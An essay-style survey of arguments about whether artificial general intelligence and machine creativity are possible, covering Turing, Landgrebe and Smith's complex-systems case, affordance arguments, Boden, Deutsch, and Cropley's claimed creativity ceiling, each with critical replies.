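Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an early example of how hard it can be to work out a program from its behaviour. He had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He didn't think anyone could learn enough from the replies, even in a thousand years, to predict the reply to a number they had not yet tried.

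The arithmetic supports him. A program that replies once every two seconds gives about 16 billion replies in a thousand years, which covers less than two millionths of the 10^16 possible inputs. Testing every program of that size and eliminating those that give a wrong reply is no better. Even if each unit of storage held a single binary digit, there would be 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs to check.

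Turing told this story to defend machine intelligence against the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers every situation a person might face, such as a red and a green traffic light coming on together. He agreed that nobody could write such rules of conduct, but argued that human behaviour might still follow undiscovered laws of nature. Similarly, someone who failed to find the rules behind the Manchester program would be wrong to conclude that it had none.

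Some later writers apply the example to the brain, under the name "Turing's Wager". They argue that if nobody can infer a small program from its replies, nobody will infer a detailed model of a brain in a reasonable time. This is a fair warning against trying to copy a brain from behaviour alone. However, neuroscientists can also look inside the brain, while Turing's challenge didn't allow anyone to look inside the program. Some programs are also easier to infer than others. Two or three replies are enough to guess that a program doubles numbers, while Turing presumably wrote his to be opaque. Human behaviour can't be entirely like Turing's program, because language models predict people's next words better than chance.

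### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company, and the philosopher Smith have worked out the most detailed argument that human intelligence is beyond modelling. They started with conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that an AGI would have to converse as people do, that no mathematical model can capture human conversation, and that AGI is therefore impossible. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) extends this to intelligence as a whole. In outline:

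1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm puts a mathematical model into practice.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a human organism in its surroundings.
3. Nobody can make a mathematical model of such a system that is good enough to reproduce its behaviour.
4. A machine with human-level intelligence would need a model of that kind.
5. Therefore nobody can build an AGI.

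A complex system, in the ordinary sense, has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour can't readily be derived from them. Landgrebe and Smith are stricter. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven properties they list:

- The system's parts and boundaries change over time.
- Different kinds of parts interact in different ways.
- Several of the basic physical forces act together.
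- The system is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages are a poor guide to what one history will look like.
- Energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- Its behaviour depends on a changing context.
- It is chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Organisms have all seven properties. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system as long as it stays under control.

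Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith also define complex systems in their book as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. This definition makes it trivially true that nobody can model complex systems that well, so the claim that needs proof is that human intelligence is such a system. Defining complex systems by the seven properties avoids this circularity, but then someone has to show that those properties prevent useful modelling.

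Some properties of complex systems clearly don't rule out modelling on their own. Three bodies moving under gravity can be chaotic, and mathematicians have no general formula for their paths. Yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought a sample home, and it deliberately hit another asteroid to change its course. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, takes these missions as a sign that people can often find a good enough approximation if they want one badly enough. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the solar system is close to a logic system, and the weather is certainly harder to model. Even so, the missions show that a system with no exact solution can still have a usable model.

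### A gamble with two averages

The formal part of their argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories. For a changing quantity X(t), this means

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞.

The left side is the average over a single history, followed for longer and longer, and the right side is the average over every history that might have happened. Rolling a fair die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who roll once each.

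Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The expected factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5 per cent a round.

If she starts with £100 and plays two rounds, she is equally likely to end with £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, as expected, but she loses money in three of the four cases. One win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.95. After 100 rounds the average over all possible histories is about £13,150, which is high because of a few very lucky players. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 pence. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and about 86 in 100 get fewer.

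So a forecast based on the average over all players would be badly wrong for almost every one of them. But the gamble isn't hard to model. The paragraph above is a model of it, and a short program could calculate the chance of every possible result. The right quantity to average is the change in the logarithm of a player's wealth. In each round the logarithm rises by 0.405 or falls by 0.511, an average loss of 0.053, and over a long game almost every player's own average approaches that figure.

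Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this. They say the simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, because these have no recurring patterns to model. That is a much stronger claim than non-ergodicity, and the gamble does not support it.

### From the gamble to machine learning

Most machine learning works by reducing the average error on a set of examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

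where f is the model, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct output and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. A standard theorem guarantees, under certain conditions, that a model with a low error on enough examples will also have a low error on new cases. One condition is that the examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. When they don't, engineers call it distribution shift.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a machine meets after training will always include some unlike its training examples. A guarantee that depends on new cases resembling those examples therefore never applies. They conclude that nobody can collect adequate training data for intelligence.

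Landgrebe and Smith's argument conflates non-ergodicity with distribution shift. Suppose a box holds dice, half of them loaded to land on six and half on one, and someone takes out a die at random and keeps rolling it. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run average depends on which die she took, but nothing about it changes over time, and a program trained on many such dice would recognise the type after a few rolls. Distribution shift can also happen in an ergodic process. A car's vision system trained on pictures taken in summer may fail in the snow, even though the seasons come round regularly. For their argument to work, Landgrebe and Smith would have to argue directly that the world keeps changing in ways that no past data reveal.

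The other gap in the argument is that a system can lose a guarantee and still work. Suppose a program has learned to add from three-digit examples. It will also manage ten digits if it has learned the rule for carrying, but not if it has memorised the answers. The distribution has shifted by the same amount in both cases, and the theorem covers neither. Newton's laws fitted falling objects and planets long before anyone launched a satellite, and they worked for satellites too. A system can also keep taking in data once it is in use. Weather forecasters can't predict rain a month ahead, so they put new measurements into their models several times a day.

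Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10^40 of these makes sense, that leaves 10^40 sentences, vastly more than people have ever written. Most long requests to a chatbot are therefore new, and it answers many of them sensibly. Language models may well fail on deeper kinds of novelty, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to specify which kinds.

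Chatbots have also weakened Landgrebe and Smith's argument about conversation. In 2019 they named three obstacles to training a machine to converse: no known type of model fits human dialogue, its endless variety means there can never be enough data, and much of what people mean is missing from the words they use. Siri and Alexa were among the leading systems at the time, and Landgrebe and Smith could fairly write that nobody had come close to building such a machine. Chatbots now converse on almost any subject after training on a finite amount of text. Landgrebe and Smith don't regard this as mastery of language, and the systems do still misunderstand people. But if endless variety made the task impossible, training should have failed well before now. Language varies endlessly partly because people keep combining familiar words and patterns, and a learner can pick those up.

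### How good the model has to be

Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, thinks that Landgrebe and Smith have at most shown a practical impossibility. He distinguishes the claim that mathematicians know no method for fully modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith make the second claim in their book, and give the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a program could decide whether any given program halts, and Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. Instead, they explain why each known method falls short. They say that any new method would need a bigger advance than calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no such advance will come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers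 couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also objects to the idea that an AGI needs a full model of the brain. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same steps. For example, two programs can both sort a list of names, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by sorting each half and merging them. Each simulates the other without emulating it. He says an AGI only has to simulate, and its ability has to fall somewhere within the human range rather than match any particular person's.

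Rapaport adds that a model which left nothing out would be useless. A balloonist who had to track every atom of gas would never get off the ground, but can fly by tracking only temperature and pressure. People also get by with partial models. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport would rather measure reliability by counting serious accidents.

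Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say nobody has any idea how to model a complex system at any level of exactness, and give the example of a parrot that immediately masters a new situation it meets while foraging. This is a reasonable account of what we don't yet understand, but as an argument about the future, it relies on present ignorance, which was Rapaport's complaint. Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI also requires only that a machine cope about as adequately as people do.

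Rapaport asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples, has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith answer that blood flows turbulently through the vessels that supply the neurons, and that the brain's electrical activity has some features of turbulence. The point about blood is weak, because air also swirls unpredictably around a computer's fan, and nobody needs to model that air to reproduce the computer's calculations. The electrical activity would matter more if someone showed that thinking depends on its fine detail.

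Simon, a philosopher in Montreal, asks what the builder is supposed to reproduce. Nobody can model a particular hurricane well enough to predict long in advance which houses it will hit, but meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves like one. Someone who wants her own mind to survive in a computer may need a model that accurately predicts a particular mind. For an AGI, a model that behaves like a mind in general is enough, because an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

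Turing had made much the same point about the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

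Simon also doubts that computers can't be complex systems. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The rules are simple, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Training a neural network can also be non-ergodic, because it may get stuck with one group of settings and never reach the others. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a program whose output looks like that of a complex system is still a logic system. Perhaps it is, but a builder needs only the output. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that only a complex system can behave intelligently, and Simon rightly says that this isn't obvious.

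### The answers of October 2026

Defenders of AGI sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of it in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs K, and any permitted error ε, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b),

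that differs from f by less than ε for every x in K. Here A, b and C are numbers that training could adjust, and σ is a fixed curve that the network applies at each of its hidden units. Any continuous curve will do for σ as long as it isn't a polynomial.

The idea is easiest to see with one input. A steep S-shaped curve is close to 0 on one side of a point and close to 1 on the other, so it forms a step. Subtracting a second step that starts a little further along leaves a bump. With enough narrow bumps of the right heights, the network can approximate any continuous curve, much as the bars of a bar chart can. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

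In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why the universal approximation theorem doesn't show that neural networks can model complex systems. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It covers a fixed function on a bounded set, whereas real environments are open and keep changing. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they say non-ergodic processes may not have.

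They are right about training. Van Rooij and colleagues also centred their case on the difficulty of finding the program, and the approximation theorem doesn't resolve that difficulty. The point about bounded sets is less convincing. A camera with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness can only produce pictures from one fixed, finite set. A picture of a scene that nobody has met before still belongs to that set, so the theorem covers it, even if the scene is hard to respond to.

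The right response to the same words often changes from one moment to the next, so a stable function can't always find it from the words alone. "Yes" can be a good answer at noon and a bad one five minutes later. But the function can take the whole conversation so far as its input, and then the two cases are different inputs. Modelling would be in trouble if no rule determined the suitable responses even from the full history and the present scene. Landgrebe and Smith don't show this, and if it were true, it would be hard to see what makes a person's response suitable.

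They also answer the argument, based on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a computer could simulate a brain because it could simulate any physical system. The simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state. A brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Storing one byte for each particle would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, and no instrument could take the measurements. Even a perfect simulation, they add, would only reproduce one history of one brain and could not forecast what its surroundings will do.

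The point about measurement is a strong argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't apply to designs that aren't copies. Forecasting seems to me the wrong test. Each of us also has "one history of one brain", and a simulated person who coped with life as well as a real one would be an AGI even if neither could predict next month's weather.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people can't obtain the models, equations and starting conditions for a complex system. They concede that the system's dynamics might be computable if people knew them. Their argument would therefore make AGI infeasible in practice, which is close to what Rapaport said they had shown. Yet they describe their thesis as covering every machine that anyone will ever build.

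### How do brains manage it?

According to *Why machines will still not rule the world*, intelligence is the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and the human brain has this ability. Landgrebe and Smith are also strict materialists, which raises the question of how the brain, a physical organ, does what they say no machine can.

They say little about this except that we evolved to cope and that much practical intelligence is unconscious. The claim that people handle new situations well "without any preparation" is also hard to accept, because a person who does so has years of childhood behind her, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape her nervous system.

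Simon doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. They can't predict whether it will rain on a given street at a given time a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People offend their friends by accident and elect con men. We don't cope if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of all these systems, and if it means getting by with rules of thumb, rough statistics and precautions, a computer may be able to do it too. Landgrebe and Smith say that the argument Simon criticises is his version and not their own, but they accept that his version fails.

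Landgrebe and Smith could still hold that brains manage without models, through physical processes that no algorithm captures. They would then need to explain which processes those are and what they contribute. It would also be odd to insist that a builder must have a full mathematical model before making anything that copes, since evolution made brains without one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves note that engineers have no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aeroplane. Factories still make tyres and test them on the road.

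If Landgrebe and Smith are right about modelling, we can't expect to write down the equations of a whole brain and run them, or to guarantee that a trained system will work in every situation it meets. These limits are serious for anyone planning to put such a system in charge of a power grid, but people can still train systems, test them in new situations and keep the ones that do well.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

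Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They are interested in affordances, a psychologist's term for the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. A chair affords sitting, and in an emergency it affords breaking a window. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence requires an ability to find and exploit new affordances.
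2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can only deal with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. Therefore an algorithm can't have general intelligence.

Kauffman often uses the example of an engine block, which can power a car but also serve as the frame of a tractor, hold down papers or crack a coconut on one of its corners. These uses have no natural order, and nobody could deduce from its use in a car that it can crack a coconut. New uses also appear whenever people acquire new goals or objects. For example, heavy objects could be used as paperweights only after paper was invented.

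So nobody can give a machine a complete list of what things are for. Early AI researchers who tried to write down common sense fact by fact ran into this kind of problem. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman go much further and rule out AGI within what they call the current algorithmic frame of AI research. That would exclude every program on an ordinary computer, including those that learn. A fundamentally different kind of machine might still be possible.

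The argument is weak where it infers that no algorithm can find an object's uses because nobody can list them all. A robot that has to open a coconut doesn't need a stored list of tools that includes engine blocks. It could search for something heavy and hard with a sharp corner, and find an engine block that way. Similarly, a mathematician can't list every theorem in advance, but a program can still search for a proof when she needs one.

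Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that somebody had to tell the robot to consider weight, hardness and corners, so it is only rearranging possibilities that its designer supplied. That is true of the robot as I have described it, but a hundred yes-or-no properties distinguish about 10^30 kinds of object, so a designer can supply far more possibilities than she could imagine. A person also starts out with senses and a nervous system that she didn't choose. The three think that organisms differ from robots because they maintain themselves and so have goals of their own. This may well explain why a hungry animal cares about coconuts, but it is less clear why having its own goals would make the animal better at working out how to open one.

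There is also some experimental evidence in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), where simulated players learned hide-and-seek by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over using ramps. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers learned to get on top of a box, ride it across the floor and drop into the shelter. The researchers hadn't known that their simulation allowed this.

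A critic can fairly say that the simulated world was tiny and that its rules fixed everything that could happen. The learning was also extremely slow by human standards. Still, an algorithm discovered a use for a box that its designers had not thought of. Defenders of the argument would have to explain how uses in the real world are different, since real objects also obey fixed physical laws.

### Designs found by experiment

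In *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2006 workshop on AGI, Richard Loosemore (2007) argues that people can build an AGI, but that complexity prevents them from deriving its design from a description of the behaviour they want.

The Game of Life illustrates his worry. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One pattern of five cells, the glider, re-forms itself every four turns one square further along the diagonal, although the rules contain nothing about movement. Someone who wanted gliders but didn't yet have the rules would have no way to calculate them from that goal. There are 2^18, or 262,144, possible sets of rules that depend only on whether a cell is alive and how many living neighbours it has. The practical method is to try some and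 watch what happens, which is how Conway found his.

Loosemore thinks that intelligence must involve at least some complexity of this sort, because its mechanisms learn, develop and affect one another. A designer might choose mechanisms that look sensible on a small scale, such as neat ways to represent facts and reason with them, but she would have no good reason to expect the full system to be intelligent. Loosemore recommends building many variants, staying close to what psychologists know about human thinking, and measuring how changes to the parts affect the whole.

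Turing had proposed something like this in 1950. He suggested that instead of programming an adult mind, people should write a program for a child's mind and educate it. They wouldn't get it right the first time, so they would have to teach one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change to fix it. He also expected that the teacher would often have very little idea what was going on inside the machine.

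One objection is that engineers can avoid designs they don't understand. A modern chip has billions of transistors, but its designers arrange them in blocks that affect each other only in limited ways, so they can work out what the whole chip will do. Perhaps someone could design an AGI the same way. Loosemore gives reasons to think that intelligence needs messier interactions than a chip does, but he doesn't prove it.

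A more practical worry is that the experiments would take too long. Thirty yes-or-no design choices give about a billion designs, and testing them one at a time for a week each would take some 20 million years. The method therefore works only if partial successes show which designs to try next.

Neural networks often provide that kind of guidance. Training changes billions of numbers in small steps that tend to reduce the error, and nobody derives those numbers from a description of the desired behaviour. Researchers also found many of the larger design choices by experiment. This follows the spirit of Loosemore's advice, although today's developers haven't stayed close to human psychology as he recommended. He may also have underestimated how regular the results of such experiments can be. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's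 prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. Developers can therefore use small models to estimate how well a large one will predict text, but they can't predict everything it will be able to do.

Anyone who builds this way has to plan for many failed designs. She will also know much less about the finished system than a bridge engineer knows about a bridge, and most of what she knows will come from the situations in which someone has tested it.

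## Human creativity: the arguments and the experiments

Some critics say that a system will never have an idea of its own, even if it passes every test its builder sets. Researchers usually call an idea creative if it is both new and valuable. Some of these critics deny that a machine could produce such ideas, while others accept that it might but deny that this would count as creativity.

### Lovelace's objection

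In 1843, Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the evidence available to her and had not proved a limit on later machines. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated a digital machine that thinks for itself, if such a machine is possible.

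He then considered two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that people can't be sure their own original work didn't grow from something a teacher once told them. That is fair, but it might only show that people are less original than they think. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly.

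Turing's best point is that we tend to assume, wrongly, that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody learns the best opening move by reading them. A programmer who writes a set of rules hasn't thought of everything the rules can produce. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned to beat him. If Lovelace's objection means that a machine can't outdo the person who programmed it, Samuel's program refutes it.

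Defenders of the objection often argue that the programmer still deserves the credit. Wang's team replies in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018) that this doesn't fit a system that learns from experience. NARS, for example, changes its memory as it works, so it may solve the same problem differently the second time. Two copies with different histories end up with different beliefs and skills. Wang's team would therefore credit the system. Either way, who gets the credit doesn't affect whether the machine can do the work.

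Turing also suggested a more interesting version of the objection, comparing a mind to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron may set off others. Suppose each idea leads on average to r further ideas. If r is below 1, one idea grows on average into 1/(1 − r) ideas in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If r is above 1, the chain may never end. Turing thought most human minds are below this threshold and asked whether a machine could be above it. He didn't claim the analogy proved anything, but it suggests an experiment. Researchers could give a system one idea, leave it alone for a month and see whether it was still producing useful new ones at the end. If it was, that would refute the claim that machines only respond briefly to what people put into them.

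### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued that creativity is part of ordinary human intelligence and that AI can model it. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has ever had. A pupil who works out for herself that there are infinitely many prime numbers is creative in the first sense, even though Euclid proved it long ago. Boden thinks the first sense is the one that needs explaining, because historic discoveries come from the same kind of thinking.

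She then describes three ways in which people come up with new ideas:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or theory, such as a new tune in a traditional form.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules of the style or theory. For example, chemists had thought of organic molecules as open strings of carbon atoms until August Kekulé proposed that benzene is a ring.

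Boden thought combining ideas was the hardest of these for a computer, though most people would guess it is the easiest. A program can make endless combinations, but it needs to know a lot about the world to pick out the good ones. The joke-writing program JAPE had a network of over 30,000 words and other units, which allows about 450 million pairs. Its programmers gave it strict rules for choosing among them, and it produced riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Boden's harder example was Shakespeare's line about sleep that "knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". A reader has to know about knitting, mending and worry to see why it is apt.

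Language models have since learned a huge number of such associations from text, and a chatbot can easily explain the line. This is weak evidence of creativity, because critics have explained Shakespeare for centuries and the chatbot may be repeating them. But the obstacle Boden identified in 2009 is now much smaller.

Sceptics are now more likely to say that machines can combine but can't transform. For example, *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (University of Essex, 2025) warns that generative models may "reinforce combinatorial rather than conceptual creativity". A machine would refute the stronger claim, that machines can never transform, if it dropped a rule that experts had taken for granted and produced work that they came to value. Genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a program and keep those that work, can easily change the rules of a style, but it is difficult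 to find a change worth making.

Boden also warns that no sharp line separates exploring from transforming, since any change of rule, however small, allows something that was impossible before. Anyone who tests the sceptics' claim should therefore name the rule in advance. Even if machines never transformed anything, they might still match most people. Boden says that professional artists and scientists, including those whose work is new to history, mostly explore.

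### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried to turn Lovelace's objection into an examination. They thought that Turing's test encouraged programmers to build systems that trick people. Under their test, a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. The output comes from a process that the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault.
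3. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, can't explain how the machine produced it.

The third condition is difficult to apply because it doesn't specify what counts as an explanation. The designer of a language model can explain any output by listing the multiplications that led to it, and by that standard no digital computer could pass. If a person must be able to follow the explanation, such as why the model produced a certain ending for a story, almost any large neural network passes, even when the story is bad. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) makes a related point on the sceptics' side, that a surprising result need not be creative.

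The test also measures the designer's understanding of a system better than it measures the system's creativity. A program could pass on Monday and fail on Friday because its designer had spent the week studying it, even though neither the program nor its stories had changed. For the same reason, a human novelist would fail if neuroscience fully explained how the brain works.

According to R&D World, the AI researcher Mark Riedl criticized the test for having no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, a judge chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, for example a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine must produce a work that satisfies the judge, and a referee checks that an average person could do the same. The judge can keep adding constraints to see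 where the machine fails. Lovelace 2.0 gives a builder something useful to measure, but it tests whether a machine can be inventive on request, which the original objection allowed.

### Emotion and autonomy

Another group of sceptics thinks creativity needs an inner life. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Holyoak (2026), a psychologist who has defended a similar view, describes the claim that human creativity depends on emotion and subjective experience, and that no non-biological computer could ever have these. He also stresses autonomy. Creative people want to create, and they choose their own goals and judge their own work as they go.

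As with consciousness in general, a machine's lack of feelings matters to a builder only if it makes the work worse. Experts could test that by judging poems without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. If a machine without feelings regularly matched good poets, that would refute the claim that good poetry requires feelings. The test assumes that the machine has no feelings, but critics who make this claim already believe that.

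Autonomy is easier to test, because researchers can see whether a system sets itself worthwhile tasks. NARS can derive new goals from its original ones, and a derived goal can become stronger than the original and even suppress it. Wang's team regards this as the core of autonomy, though it is very different from an artist deciding what to paint.

### Deutsch on explanations

David Deutsch, the physicist who extended Church's and Turing's ideas to nature, is sure that AGI is possible. He thinks people are failing to build it because they don't understand creativity. In a newspaper version of his essay, carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people from apes and existing programs. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by extracting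 theories from data. Nobody knows how to write a program that does the same, and he expects the missing idea to come from philosophy.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that the usual way of developing AI can't lead to AGI. Engineers set a testable goal and improve the program until it meets that goal. A chess program, for example, gets better by focusing more and more narrowly on moves that might win. But an AGI could decide to lose because it had found a funnier move, or give up chess and invent another game. It can criticise and replace its goals like any other ideas, so nobody can specify in advance what it should output.

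Deutsch also argues that the answer can't be very complicated. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the necessary information must lie in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, or roughly 9 megabytes at two bits per letter, not counting longer insertions and deletions. But those letters only work together with the rest of an ape's genome, so knowing that the difference is small doesn't help someone who can't build an artificial ape, which nobody has done.

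Goertzel replied to Deutsch in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI is possible but blamed the slow progress on weak hardware, a lack of money and the difficulty of making many parts of a mind work together. Computing power and funding have both grown enormously since then, and AI systems have improved with them, which supports his first two points. The third looks weaker, because language models improved mainly through developers enlarging one basic design rather than joining many different ones together.

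The best reason to doubt that philosophy must come first is in Deutsch's 2019 essay. He says human evolution is the only known case in which thought began, and evolution had no theory of explanations. He considers evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a simulated world. He objects that this would cause vast suffering, which may be an excellent reason not to do it but doesn't show that it would fail.

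Deutsch and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, discussed what would prove Deutsch wrong at an event on 24 September 2025, described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future model, GPT-8, that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If developers had trained such a model by the usual methods, without a new theory of creativity, it would refute his claim that philosophy must come first.

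Like Hassabis's test with general relativity, this requires far more than AGI in the usual sense. A fairer test would be whether a system can find a problem nobody gave it and explain something experts hadn't understood. Experts could recognise success even if nobody could write the answer down beforehand.

### Cropley's ceiling

In November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published a calculation of the limit on language models' creativity. Dolan (2025) explains in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* that Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model picks each word according to its probability. After "The cat sat on the", for example, "mat" is likely, so it fits well but is not at all new, while "red wrench" is new but makes little sense.

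If a word has probability p, Cropley takes its effectiveness to be p and its novelty to be 1 − p. Its creativity is then

C = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

The square can't be negative, so C can't exceed 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when p is one half. Cropley compares this maximum with scores for human work and places it at the boundary between amateurs and professionals. He said in a release from the University of South Australia (2025) that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM never will.

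The algebra is right, but it applies to people as well as machines. A reader who knows English can also assign a probability to each word Shakespeare wrote. If effectiveness is p and novelty is 1 − p, Shakespeare can't score above 0.25 either. The human scores Cropley uses for comparison must come from a different way of measuring creativity, so it isn't clear what the comparison means.

The formula also fails for anything longer than a word. Suppose every word in a text is very predictable, with a probability of 0.9. The probability of a 100-word passage is then 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and for 1,000 words it is about 1 in 10^46. If p is the probability of the whole text, its novelty is almost 1 and its effectiveness almost 0, so clear instructions for a washing machine would count as highly original and almost useless. We could average the scores of the individual words instead, but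 that would miss what makes most good writing original, such as a new plot told in ordinary sentences.

The figure of 0.25 also depends on measuring novelty as 1 − p, which Dolan notes is a simplification. Information theorists usually measure an event's surprise as −log₂ p. With that measure, the product peaks at about 0.53 bits, when p is about 0.37. Surprise measured this way has no upper limit, so there is no reason to read the peak as a percentage of the best possible creativity.

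Finally, how likely an answer is doesn't determine how good it is. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played an excellent move against the champion Lee Sedol that it had estimated a human would choose with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo also judged moves in other ways, such as by looking ahead and using what it had learned from games against itself. Similarly, a language model can write many drafts, and a separate test can choose between them. Cropley's analysis assumes that the model only outputs likely words, and he accepts that a new architecture might do better.

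This argument fails, but his conclusion could still be true. Refuting it would require a language model to produce, by itself, work that expert judges ranked among the best by professionals without knowing who wrote it. According to Dolan, Cropley cites tests in which AI stories and solutions ranked only around the 40th to 50th percentile of human work.

### Tests of people and models

Psychologists often measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, in which people give many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for a brick or a paperclip. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A computer scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning, which it estimates from the words that usually appear near them in ordinary text.

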